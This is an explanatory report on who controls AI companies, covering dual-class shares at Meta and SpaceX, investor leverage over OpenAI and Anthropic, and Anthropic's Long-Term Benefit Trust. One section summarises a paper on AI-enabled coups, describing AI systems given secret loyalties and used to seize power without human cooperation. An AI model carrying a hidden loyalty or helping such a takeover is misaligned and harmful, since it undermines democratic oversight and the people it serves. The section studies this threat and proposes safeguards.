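Shareholders can also put proposals to the annual meeting. At Meta's 2026 meeting, all ten shareholder proposals failed by wide margins, according to Barchart's *Meta Platforms investors reject proposals as Zuckerberg bets big on AI*. One asked for a plan to give every share one vote, and another asked Meta to publish voting results by share class. Meta does not do this, so outside shareholders have to infer how they voted as a group.

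If Zuckerberg voted against every proposal, the totals give a rough range for each proposal's support among other shareholders. He controls more than half of the votes, so the others cast less than 50% of the total. They must also have cast at least 27.1%, the support that the most popular proposal received. Dividing each proposal's total by those two limits gives the range. The totals in the table come from corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*.

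| Proposal in 2026 | All votes | Outside votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual vote on executive pay | 27.1% | 54% to 100% |
| One vote per share | 26.5% | 53% to 98% |
| Publish results by share class | 20.1% | 40% to 74% |
| Oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 20% to 38% |
| Link executive pay to child safety | 3.4% | 7% to 13% |

Most outside votes at Meta favoured equal voting and an annual vote on pay, but both proposals failed. The equal-voting proposal had failed before. Its supporters estimated that it won 88% of outside votes in 2025, according to *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta*, published by PRI, an investor network backed by the United Nations. An earlier version on PRI's site gives 84% for 2024. Railpen, a British pension investor, also found in its *PRE-declaration* (2026) that two proposals about the share classes had probably won a majority of independent shareholders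 in 2025.

The demand that Meta publish voting results by share class has also made little progress. An earlier proposal won 17.13% of all votes, according to PRI's *Disclosure of voting results based on class of shares at Meta*. The proposals on AI data and child safety, however, would have failed even without Zuckerberg's votes, because most outside votes were also against them.

### SpaceX after it absorbed xAI

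Musk has more durable control at SpaceX than he sought at OpenAI, and SpaceX now develops AI as well as rockets. He founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada public benefit corporation. xAI gave up that status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, so its directors no longer had a duty to weigh the public's interests when SpaceX acquired it in February 2026. Musk confirmed that May that xAI would no longer exist as a separate company and that its products would move to the SpaceXAI brand, as it-daily's *Following the merger* reports. SpaceX went public in June at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion.

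SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed nine days before the final version took effect, gives the number of shares the company expected to have after the listing. Each Class A share has one vote, and each Class B share has ten.

| Holder and class | Shares (billions) | Votes (billions) | Percentage of votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Musk, Class B | 5.22 | 52.19 | 81.1% |
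| Musk, Class A | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.3% |
| Others, Class B | 0.48 | 4.77 | 7.4% |
| Others, Class A | 6.53 | 6.53 | 10.2% |

Musk has 46% of the company's shares and 82.4% of the votes. Buyers in the offering were to pay $75 billion for about 4% of the shares and less than 1% of the votes.

SpaceX's certificate of formation, the Texas equivalent of a certificate of incorporation, further protects Musk's control. Holders of Class B stock elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five on the present board of eight. All shareholders together elect the other three, so Musk's 82.4% of the votes decides those seats as well. Only a majority of the Class B shares can remove him as chief executive, chair or director, and he owns 91.6% of them. The board therefore cannot dismiss him as chief executive, as it could under the usual rules, even if the other seven directors all agree that he should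 go.

About 1.3 billion of Musk's Class B shares are an award he has not yet earned. Most of them vest only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and establishes a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants. The rest require data centres in space. Musk can already vote all these shares, which carry about 20% of the company's votes. Without them he would have 78% of the votes.

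Musk's unvested shares could preserve his control of the board even if he sold all his vested ones. A Class B share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it, so his sales would shrink Class B. If the other Class B holders kept their shares, his unvested shares would then make up about 73% of the class. He would have less than half of the total votes but would still elect five of the eight directors. He would forfeit the unvested shares if he left his job, but nobody else could force him to leave.

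SpaceX also makes it hard for outside shareholders to object formally. To submit most proposals, shareholders must hold at least $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares for six months, and must solicit the holders of 67% of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18% of the votes, so they cannot meet the 67% requirement without asking for his support.

### Thinking Machines Lab

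The best-known weighted director's vote at an AI company belongs to Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer of OpenAI who runs the startup Thinking Machines Lab. Murati was raising $2 billion at a $10 billion valuation in a deal led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Palazzolo and Mascarenhas report in *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal* that the terms gave her a board vote equal to all the other directors' votes plus one.

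Palazzolo, in *VCs Are Giving AI Founders Ever More Leverage*, describes Murati's majority of the board votes as essentially a full veto over decisions such as accepting an acquisition offer or firing executives. It is more than a veto, because she can also pass a motion that every other director opposes. The founding team's shares reportedly carry 100 times the usual votes, which would help protect her seat. With that weighting, the team could outvote all other shareholders while holding just over 1% of the company.

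Nnamdi Okike, a venture capitalist at 645 Ventures, objected that such a vote "invalidates the core function of the board." In Fortune's *The new extreme in founder-friendly deals* (2025), Okike predicted that the arrangement would stay rare because most investors would refuse it. If a company's results disappoint, later investors can demand ordinary terms before they invest.

The reports describe terms from the spring of 2025, before the deal closed. They do not establish that the final contracts included the weighted vote or that it is still in force.

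### The debate over founder control

Supporters of founder control argue that it lets a company pursue long projects without giving in to shareholders who want profits sooner. In 2025, SpaceX had revenue of $18.7 billion and lost $4.9 billion, but it spent $20.7 billion on equipment and facilities, including $12.7 billion for AI. A chief executive whom shareholders could dismiss might have had to spend less. But investors were willing to buy $75 billion of new shares a few months later, so they might not have objected to the spending.

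At an AI developer, the same protection could help a founder who wanted to delay a lucrative model until it was safer. Outside investors could complain about the lost revenue but could not replace the founder with someone more compliant. The protection would apply equally to a founder who released the model too early, so its value for safety depends on the founder having good judgement and keeping it for decades.

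Ritter's figures offer some evidence that founder control is good for investors. Lichtenberg reports that technology companies that listed with two or more share classes since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of unusually promising companies are best placed to demand extra votes, so their companies might have done as well with a single class. Wasserman's surveys of private startups found lower valuations where founders kept control, but this too may reflect differences between the companies rather than the effect of control.

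The main objection to founder control is that nobody can remove a founder who turns out to be wrong. Before SpaceX's listing, the Californian public pension fund CalPERS and two New York officials criticised about half a dozen of the company's planned rules in a letter. They relied on press reports that put Musk's share at 79% of the votes and 42% of the equity. According to Fortune (2026), the filing contained every rule they had criticised, and Musk's share of the votes was higher than 79%.

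Shareholders who cannot outvote a founder can sell their shares or sue. Selling may lower the share price but does not change who runs the company, and lawsuits can have more effect. In November 2025, Zuckerberg and other Meta directors agreed to settle a shareholder lawsuit over privacy for $190 million. Supporters of the equal-vote proposal cite the settlement as evidence of poor accountability. SpaceX has limited shareholders' ability to sue by requiring them to bring most disputes in a Texas business court, or in arbitration if a court refuses to transfer them there.

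One compromise is to give founders extra votes for a limited time. The Council of Institutional Investors, an American association of large shareholders, recommends that companies phase out unequal votes within seven years of going public. Meta went public in 2012, so under that rule Zuckerberg's extra votes would have ended by 2019. At SpaceX, Class B holders can elect most of the directors as long as a single Class B share exists.

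### Could control of a company become control of a country?

Brockman and Sutskever's fear of a dictatorship goes well beyond the usual complaints about founders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, raises a similar concern, arguing that advanced AI could allow a small group, or even one person, to seize power in an established democracy. A coup today needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and other workers, and it can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove the need for that cooperation.

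Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him or her. Developers could give systems a secret loyalty that persists after governments and armies adopt them. Or a few people could keep for themselves the systems best at planning, hacking and designing weapons. Those who might do this include heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies, and a founder faces one fewer obstacle if the board cannot dismiss him or her.

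Holding 82% of a company's votes may not give a founder command of its systems, let alone of a country, because employees could raise the alarm and governments could intervene. Employees are a weaker check, however, if AI does most of their work. Brockman and Sutskever made a similar point to Musk about the freedom to leave. A founder in full control can also replace directors who ask for an investigation.

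Competition might be a better safeguard, since no company can easily dominate while its rivals have similarly capable systems. Davidson and colleagues doubt this balance would last. They argue that a developer with a small lead could soon be far ahead if AI takes over AI research.

Founders can also argue that someone has to control the technology, and that investors or a government might use it worse. Musk's fear of Hassabis followed similar reasoning. This argument is a reason not to transfer a founder's power to another single person or group, but it does not justify leaving all of that power with the founder.

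*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, auditing them for secret loyalties and giving more than one group access to the most powerful systems. These remedies, like most in the paper, do not involve share classes, so a company could adopt them all under a founder with absolute voting control. The founder could also abandon them, unless they were backed by a law or by a body the founder could not overrule.

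## How large investors gain influence without a board seat

A founder with a majority of the votes still needs money and computing power, and the companies that supply them can attach conditions. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic and rent it computing power, but neither elects a director. Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI by September 2024 without a vote on its board. All three companies stay off these boards largely because they also sell their own AI models.

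### Why an investor may decline a seat

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US competition law of 1914, bars anyone from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations at once. Shared directors could help rivals coordinate or learn each other's plans. US regulators apply the rule to companies as well as individuals, so in their view Amazon could not avoid it by putting one employee on Anthropic's board and a different one on its own. The law exempts small overlaps, for example when either company's competing sales are less than 2% of its total sales. A company as large as Amazon might qualify while its own models bring in little revenue, but it would have to keep checking as those sales grew.

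A seat can also bring a deal under merger review. An investor buying voting stock worth more than a set threshold, well under $200 million in recent years, generally has to notify the US government and wait before completing the purchase. The law exempts passive investors who hold 10% or less, but regulators do not consider an investor passive if it takes a board seat or competes with the company. The notification rule does not cover stock that carries no vote for directors unless the holder later converts it into voting stock. Regulators can still challenge a non-voting stake if it may substantially reduce competition.

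A board seat would also create conflicts of interest. A Google employee on Anthropic's board would owe loyalty to Anthropic while working for the company that sells Gemini, and would have to leave the room whenever the directors discussed computing contracts, prices or unreleased models. Anthropic acknowledges in its final prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors," according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*.

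A single board seat may not be worth the trouble for a large investor, since the other six directors on a board of seven can outvote whoever holds it. If the investor has a contractual right to withhold money, the directors cannot override that right by voting.

### Board observers

A board observer may attend meetings and receive papers but may not vote. Observers usually owe the company no fiduciary duty, so they can openly serve the investor that sent them. For this reason, NVCA's template contracts require an observer to keep the board's information confidential and let the company exclude the observer from sensitive discussions, particularly if the investor is a competitor. Observers can still hear about a decision and argue their case while there is time to change it. Section 8 mentions only directors and officers, and it is unsettled whether the law also covers observers.

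Microsoft had no observer at OpenAI when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and it learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. On 29 November, after Microsoft had helped Altman return, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would get a non-voting observer seat. Competition authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union were soon examining the partnership. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024. It told OpenAI that the new board's progress had made the role unnecessary, while press reports linked the decision to the regulators' scrutiny.

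A spokesperson said Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI, including through "regular stakeholder meetings," according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission. The companies had earlier had a closer link than an observer seat, as Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft director, also sat on OpenAI's board for more than three years before leaving it in March 2023.

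### Consultation, consent and equal access

The FTC report covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In January 2024, the agency ordered all five companies to provide information, which they supplied until September. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and they redacted or anonymised many details, so it is often unclear which partnership a finding describes.

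At least one partnership let the cloud company's senior executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions. These rights are weaker than a right of consent, because the developer can still act without the cloud company's approval. The staff found that some partners had used their rights more than others.

Some of the commercial terms also restricted how the developer could release its models. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. It also could not offer substantially better models on its own service to attract customers. If the developer wanted to release a powerful model to its own customers first so that it could watch closely for misuse, it might have had to renegotiate.

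The partnerships also gave cloud companies access to developers' technology, finances and staff. At least one partnership let one company's employees work in the other's teams. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation." A partner that can continue alone has less to lose from a dispute, which gives it more bargaining power even if it never threatens to leave.

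OpenAI's 2025 restructuring illustrates how a right of consent can give an investor bargaining power. OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement, and the deal they announced that October committed OpenAI to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI also gained, because Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. The terms are consistent with Microsoft trading its consent for business, but it is unclear from them what either side would have accepted if that consent had not been required.

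### Money released at milestones

An investor can announce a large sum and pay it in parts as the company meets agreed targets. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes two such agreements from Anthropic's October filing. Amazon agreed to provide up to $15 billion, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Google agreed to provide up to $20 billion by the end of 2030, subject to conditions in some of Anthropic's other computing contracts and to targets for Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. If Anthropic misses a revenue target, Google can defer the money.

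Both agreements make caution more expensive for Anthropic, though neither lets the investor decide when it releases a model. If Anthropic held back a lucrative model for safety reasons, it could miss a revenue target and lose access to money just as its income fell. If it slowed its purchases of computing, it could miss Amazon's milestones. Anthropic reports that it has historically exceeded the revenue targets, but outsiders cannot tell by how much because it redacted them from the published contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

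Anthropic's listing reduced this pressure. Google bought about $10 billion of stock alongside the public offering, which halved the conditional financing still available from Google. AMD, a chip company, had promised up to $5 billion as Anthropic received and deployed its chips, and paid $2.5 billion of that at the listing. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the public and private sales. The remaining conditional money from Amazon, Google and AMD is at most $27.5 billion, less than a quarter of that amount.

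### SoftBank's condition on OpenAI

An investor can also make its money depend on a change to the company. In OpenAI's $6.6 billion round of October 2024, investors reportedly gained the right to ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert to a for-profit structure within two years. In the spring of 2025, the Japanese technology group SoftBank attached a tighter deadline when it agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. SoftBank would provide $30 billion and bring in other investors for the rest.

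| Payment | Planned date | If OpenAI restructured in time | If it did not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | April 2025 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Second | December 2025 | $30 billion | $10 billion |
| Total | | $40 billion | $20 billion |

The deadline was 31 December 2025. OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October, and SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion in December.

SoftBank's condition made OpenAI's plan to restructure harder to abandon. If the nonprofit's directors had concluded that restructuring would harm its mission, they would have had to give up as much as $20 billion to stop it. But OpenAI's leaders had announced the plan before SoftBank made this offer, so the condition does not show that SoftBank changed their minds. The directors also kept some choice over how to restructure. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped a version that would have ended the nonprofit's control,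 and SoftBank still paid in full.

### Anthropic's suppliers as shareholders

After the listing, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google held 13.4%, according to Lichtenberg and Zinner, who both take the figures from the final prospectus. These percentages exclude the extra shares that the underwriters could buy, which would dilute both stakes slightly. At the offer price of $83, Amazon's 1.94 billion shares were worth about $161 billion and Google's 1.77 billion about $147 billion. Each company held far more than the 980 million shares that Anthropic and some existing shareholders offered to the public.

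Amazon's and Google's stakes both consist of Anthropic's Class N stock, which has the same claim on profits as the shares sold to the public but no vote except where the law requires one. That exception lets the two companies help block some amendments that would harm their class. They do not gain ordinary votes by holding the shares longer. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so the buyer gets the votes.

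Amazon also owns notes, which are loans that can convert into stock. Converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.6%, but its agreement allows conversion only while its stake stays at or below 12%, a cap that Amazon can waive. Its present stake of 14.6% is already above the cap, so the cap presumably uses a different share count. Including employees' options and the unconverted notes in the total, for example, would lower the percentage. Google's cap is 14.99%.

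The supply contracts give these companies rights that their shares do not. The table combines figures from Lichtenberg, Rijo and Zinner with the lease total from *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026).

| Supplier | Stock | Anthropic's spending commitment | Further financing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 14.6% | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | Up to $15 billion, tied to computing milestones |
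| Google | 13.4% | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | Up to $10 billion, tied partly to revenue |
| Broadcom | About $1 billion bought at the listing | $161.2 billion of equipment leases | Up to $42 billion, usable only for rent |

Anthropic owes Amazon and Google minimum payments whether or not it uses the computing. It can leave either agreement only if the supplier seriously breaches it and does not fix the breach, as Zinner explains. These terms protect Anthropic's supply as well as Amazon's and Google's income, but they make it costly to move to another supplier. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to their cloud customers. Sales through the three clouds grew from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to about 44% between January and September 2026.

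SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic through SpaceXAI, may have the simplest way of any supplier to cut Anthropic off. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceXAI's computing, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Cancelling would also hurt SpaceX. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's yearly commitment equals 63% of SpaceX's revenue. The equivalent figure for Google is about 4%, so a dispute would hurt Google less.

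### Do the contracts amount to control?

Amazon and Google do not have control in the legal sense. Under section 144 of Delaware's corporation law, a shareholder without a majority of the votes, or the right to elect most of the board, counts as controlling only if it has at least a third of the votes and the power to manage the company. Amazon and Google have no ordinary votes, so they do not meet that test, whatever their contracts contain.

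British merger law uses a lower threshold, "material influence" over a company's policy. Such influence can come from commercial dependence as well as shares. Britain's competition authority found in November 2024 that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025, it concluded that Microsoft had held such influence over OpenAI since 2019 but did not control it. Both decisions came before the much larger contracts of 2026. Lina Khan, who led the FTC when it began its study, told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

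A supplier can have a great deal of influence over a company it does not control, especially one that is short of cash. Anthropic had about $70.7 billion of commitments due in the twelve months after September 2026, which the $117 billion from its share sales would cover. But its commitments over a longer period total roughly $900 billion. If its revenue fell short, it would need suppliers to defer payments or relax conditions, and they could ask for something in return.

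The best evidence of such pressure would be a message in which a supplier tied computing, prices or a payment to a decision outside the contract, such as when to release a model or whether to keep an executive. Board minutes could then show whether the directors gave in. It would be weaker evidence if a supplier withheld money it had previously released in similar circumstances, then paid after Anthropic reversed a policy the supplier opposed.

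No public evidence of this kind exists for Anthropic. Zinner notes that a supplier's contractual rights do not show that it has used them to press the company. But outsiders would struggle to detect such pressure. Cape Fear Advisors observes that Anthropic's prospectus identifies principal shareholders and related parties by their voting stock, so Amazon and Google do not appear in the sections where investors would normally look for such dealings.

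The evidence for OpenAI is stronger. SoftBank attached a financial penalty to missing the restructuring deadline, and Microsoft's offer in November 2023 to hire Altman and his colleagues helped to reverse his dismissal. In both cases, the investor's pressure favoured what OpenAI's chief executive wanted and constrained the nonprofit's directors.

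## Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no stake in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders controls the election of the other three. Public shareholders can vote for directors, but they lose whenever the founders vote together against them, and Amazon and Google have no vote for directors. The trust is meant to let people who do not profit from Anthropic choose most of its board, but critics have doubted since 2024 that it could act against the wishes of people with a financial stake in the company.

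### From one director to four

Anthropic created the trust's special stock, Class T, when it closed a funding round in May 2023, and described the arrangement that September in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust's share of the board would grow over time and as the company raised money, and would reach a majority within four years in any event. Anthropic reasoned that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that outside checks matter more as its effects on society grow. The gradual increase also left time to correct an untried design.

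*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by the Yale law professor John Morley and co-authors, describes the trust in more detail on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum. The trust would at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three. It is a "purpose trust," which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries, and its aim is the same as Anthropic's. The trustees must therefore weigh profit as well as the mission, much as the directors do. They could elect a director who favoured faster growth without breaching their duties, provided they thought this struck the right balance.

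A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who can sue a careless trustee. According to Morley and his co-authors, the trust agreement allows enforcement by the company and by groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The trust is supposed to be independent of both. They have more reason to sue trustees who neglect the shareholders than trustees who neglect everyone else.

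Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Three ran charitable organisations: Neil "Buddy" Shah, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson. The others were Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors. By October 2026 Shah, who chairs the trust, was the only one of the original five still serving. The other trustees then were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, and the fifth seat was empty.

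Zinner takes the current rules from the final prospectus. The trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote, after giving notice to the board's Nominating and Governance Committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit. Short terms give the trustees a regular chance to drop a colleague who performs badly. They also mean that a trustee who keeps disagreeing with the others depends on them for renewal.

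The trust elected its first director, Jay Kreps, who ran the data software company Confluent, in May 2024. Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, followed in May 2025, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, in February 2026. Anthropic did not say who had appointed Liddell, but loops infers that it was the trust, because the other seats were accounted for. A certificate of incorporation in force from February 2026 gave the trust four of the board's seven seats. The trust filled the fourth in April, when it elected Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Its directors held a majority for about five weeks, until Kreps resigned.

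### Five classes of stock

The certificate of incorporation that Anthropic adopted for its listing separates claims on profits from voting power more thoroughly than those of most founder-controlled companies. Two of its five classes of stock carry a claim on profits. The other three exist only to allocate power, and two of those have a single share each.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
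| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other shareholders | One a share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

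Anthropic can raise money without adding voters by selling Class N shares. Seven suppliers and other technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, paid $26 billion for shares alongside the public offering, and Zinner reports that all of those shares were Class N. A fund that Anthropic set up for charitable and other public purposes holds another 846.8 million Class N shares, roughly 5% of the company, which were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. Whoever directs the fund's giving gets no say in the company from these shares.

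The founders' Class F share gains about 1.004 votes for every new Class A vote, which keeps the founders at 50.1%. Anthropic issued about 1.103 billion new Class A shares in the offering, counting the underwriters' option, so the Class F share gained about 1.108 billion votes at the same moment.

The same thing happens when a supplier sells its stock. If Amazon sold 100 million Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they would become Class A shares with 100 million votes, and the Class F share would gain 100.4 million.

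The co-founders also own ordinary Class A shares, about 240 million each according to Lichtenberg, or roughly 1.7 billion together. Anthropic has about 13.3 billion shares, judging by the size of Amazon's stake, and the 3.7 billion held by Amazon and Google carry no votes. On those figures, the founders' Class A shares add around 9 percentage points to the 50.1%. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would cut the addition to about 2 points and leave their majority in place.

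Anthropic needed its existing shareholders to agree to all this. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September 2026 that the company was asking them to approve the founders' special class of shares. The shareholders gave the founders a permanent majority of the general vote just before the listing made their shares easy to sell.

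### Who elects each director

The Class F share decides the general vote, which fills three seats. The table lists the directors as of early October 2026, with the rule for each seat before and after the listing.

| Director | Elected before the listing by | Seat now filled by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | Common shareholders | General vote |
| Daniela Amodei, president and chair | Common shareholders | General vote |
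| Yasmin Razavi | Voting preferred shareholders | General vote |
| Reed Hastings | Trust | Trust |
| Chris Liddell | Trust | Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Trust | Trust |
| Vacant since Jay Kreps left | Trust | Trust |

The outside investors lost power in this change. While Anthropic was private, they had their own board seat, which the founders could not fill. Now anyone who wants that seat, including Razavi, needs the founders' votes.

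Neither the trust nor the founders can easily change the arrangement alone. The founders can win a shareholder vote on an amendment or a merger, but the board has to act first, and on a full board they need the support of at least one of the trust's directors. The trust's directors can propose a change, but the founders can vote it down.

The trust has no vote on who serves as chief executive. If it wanted to replace Dario Amodei, it would have to rely on the four directors it elects, and it could remove any who refused and elect others. A four-to-three vote would be enough to dismiss him. He could remain a director, because the general vote fills his seat.

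### When the founders disagree or leave

The Class F share belongs to a limited liability company whose members are the seven co-founders: the two Amodeis, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. No founder controls it alone. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), if a majority of the continuing founders cannot agree how to vote the share, its votes generally follow the split among Class A shareholders.

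If three founders support a candidate for the board, three oppose and one abstains, the Class F votes divide in the same proportion as the Class A votes. A candidate favoured by Class A holders by 60% to 40% would therefore win by the same margin overall. In a deadlock, the Class F votes don't dilute the public shareholders' votes, though the founders can still vote their own Class A shares. A deadlock becomes more likely if one founder leaves, because the remaining six can split evenly without anyone abstaining.

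The share disappears once the company that owns it has included fewer than three founders for 90 days. Outside shareholders would then control the general vote, but they could not use it quickly. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, says the board would become classified at that point, with three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms.

Class T has no expiry date, so the trust would keep its majority after the founders had gone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as the Class F share lasts, and the trust to run it once enough of them leave. The filing also provides for the trust's share passing to another holder. KSL reports that even if the new holder had no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the certificate's rules on public benefit. Those rules mostly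 require directors to balance interests in good faith, so they would do little to stop a determined new holder.

### Checks on the trust

The founders have some influence over the trust as well as over the general vote. They can influence the trust through the Nominating and Governance Committee, which hears in advance whom the trustees want to appoint as a trustee. Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company," in which one holder or group has most of the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. KSL reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder and executive, on the committee.

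Advance notice gives the committee time to object before the trustees commit themselves, though it does not let the committee veto a candidate. A trustee who wants to keep good relations with the company may drop a candidate its president dislikes, and outsiders would never learn of it.

The trust also cannot fill all four of its seats on its own. Zinner reports that one of them requires additional approval. The trust has a majority of only one seat, so if it failed to get approval and left that seat empty, its directors would have three votes against three. Whoever can withhold the approval can therefore deny the trust its majority, at least for a time.

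Employees are the other check. Their Class E shares cover what Popular AI calls "specified protections," and Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Outside investors and suppliers have no part in that decision.

Giving employees this role has some merit, because they know far more than outside shareholders about what the models can do, and many would notice if a trust captured by an outside interest began to damage the company. But they work for the founders, who influence their pay and promotion, and those who own ordinary shares lose money if the trust delays a profitable model. A staff vote is therefore a better safeguard against a reckless trust than against reckless management.

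### The empty seat

Kreps left the board in May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. The trust had not replaced him by 7 October. For those four and a half months, it had the right to elect a majority of the board but had elected only three of the six sitting directors. Anthropic's registration statement describes the trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, a term that includes vacant seats.

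The certificate then in force let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. The table shows the result if the trust's directors all vote together and all the other directors vote against them.

| Board | Trust's directors | Other directors | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All seats filled | 4 | 3 | The trust's directors win |
| One trust seat empty, with the tie-break | 3 | 3 | The chief executive's side wins |
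| One trust seat empty, without the tie-break | 3 | 3 | The motion fails |

Suppose the board voted on a large computing contract that the trust's directors considered reckless. Those directors could reject it if the board were full, but with the seat empty, Dario Amodei and the two other directors could approve it on his tie-break. He could also use the tie-break to reverse a safety measure that the board had imposed earlier.

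In a vote on his own dismissal, the tie-break would not have applied because he would have had a conflict of interest. His ordinary vote would still have tied the motion at three to three, and a tied motion fails. If he had abstained, the trust's directors could have removed him by three votes to two.

The trust-elected directors also lost the ability to hold a meeting by themselves. The quorum is four, so four trust-elected directors can meet and act without the others. When there were only three, the other three directors could have blocked any decision by not attending.

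The trust let its majority lapse for months when it had the power to restore it. There may be a reason, such as a slow search for someone with no conflicts, but the trustees have not given one publicly. None of this shows that the two groups of directors ever voted against each other. Directors usually agree, and those the trust elected owe their duties to the company, not to the trust.

Anthropic replaced the certificate when it listed, as loops had predicted, so the tie-break may have been removed. The vacancy probably lasted until at least late October. According to KSL's account of the filing, Hastings is lead independent director, and Narasimhan and Liddell sit on the safety and risk committee, but the account names no successor to Kreps. The final prospectus confirms that the trust has the right to elect four directors, whether or not the fourth seat is filled.

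### Could shareholders overrule the trust?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked the safety practices of AI companies, raised the basic objection in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* in May 2024. Anthropic had announced that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but had not said how large it had to be. If the threshold were 90%, a few loyal shareholders could protect the trust, but if it were 60%, investors with a common financial interest might abolish the trust soon after it first made a decision they disliked.

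Stein-Perlman argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. He did not claim to know that the trust was weak, but he thought anyone who read the unpublished agreement might see at once that the trust had no real power. He added that even a strong agreement might not work in practice, since OpenAI's board had just found that formal authority did not determine who ran the company.

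Anthropic said it wanted a way to change or undo the trust because its designers thought they were unlikely to get a new institution right on the first attempt, and a trust that nobody could correct might do harm of its own. The required supermajorities were also to rise as the trust gained seats, making the structure harder to undo as more came to depend on it. That answers the charge of bad faith, but the trust's strength still depended on how large those supermajorities were.

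By October 2026 loops had a partial answer. The certificate gave other shareholders no way to override the trust. It allowed the Class T stock to become common stock, but only if the trust and supermajorities of several other classes agreed. Any power to dissolve the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private.

Stein-Perlman saw investors as the threat to the trust, but the listing left them with very little power over it, because the largest hold Class N stock and the rest cannot win a general vote without the founders. The trust is therefore safer than it looked in 2024 from shareholders who want quicker profits. If Mowshowitz is right, the people who can overrule it are the founders and employees acting together. The trust remains exposed to the company's own leadership, whose mistakes it might most need to correct.

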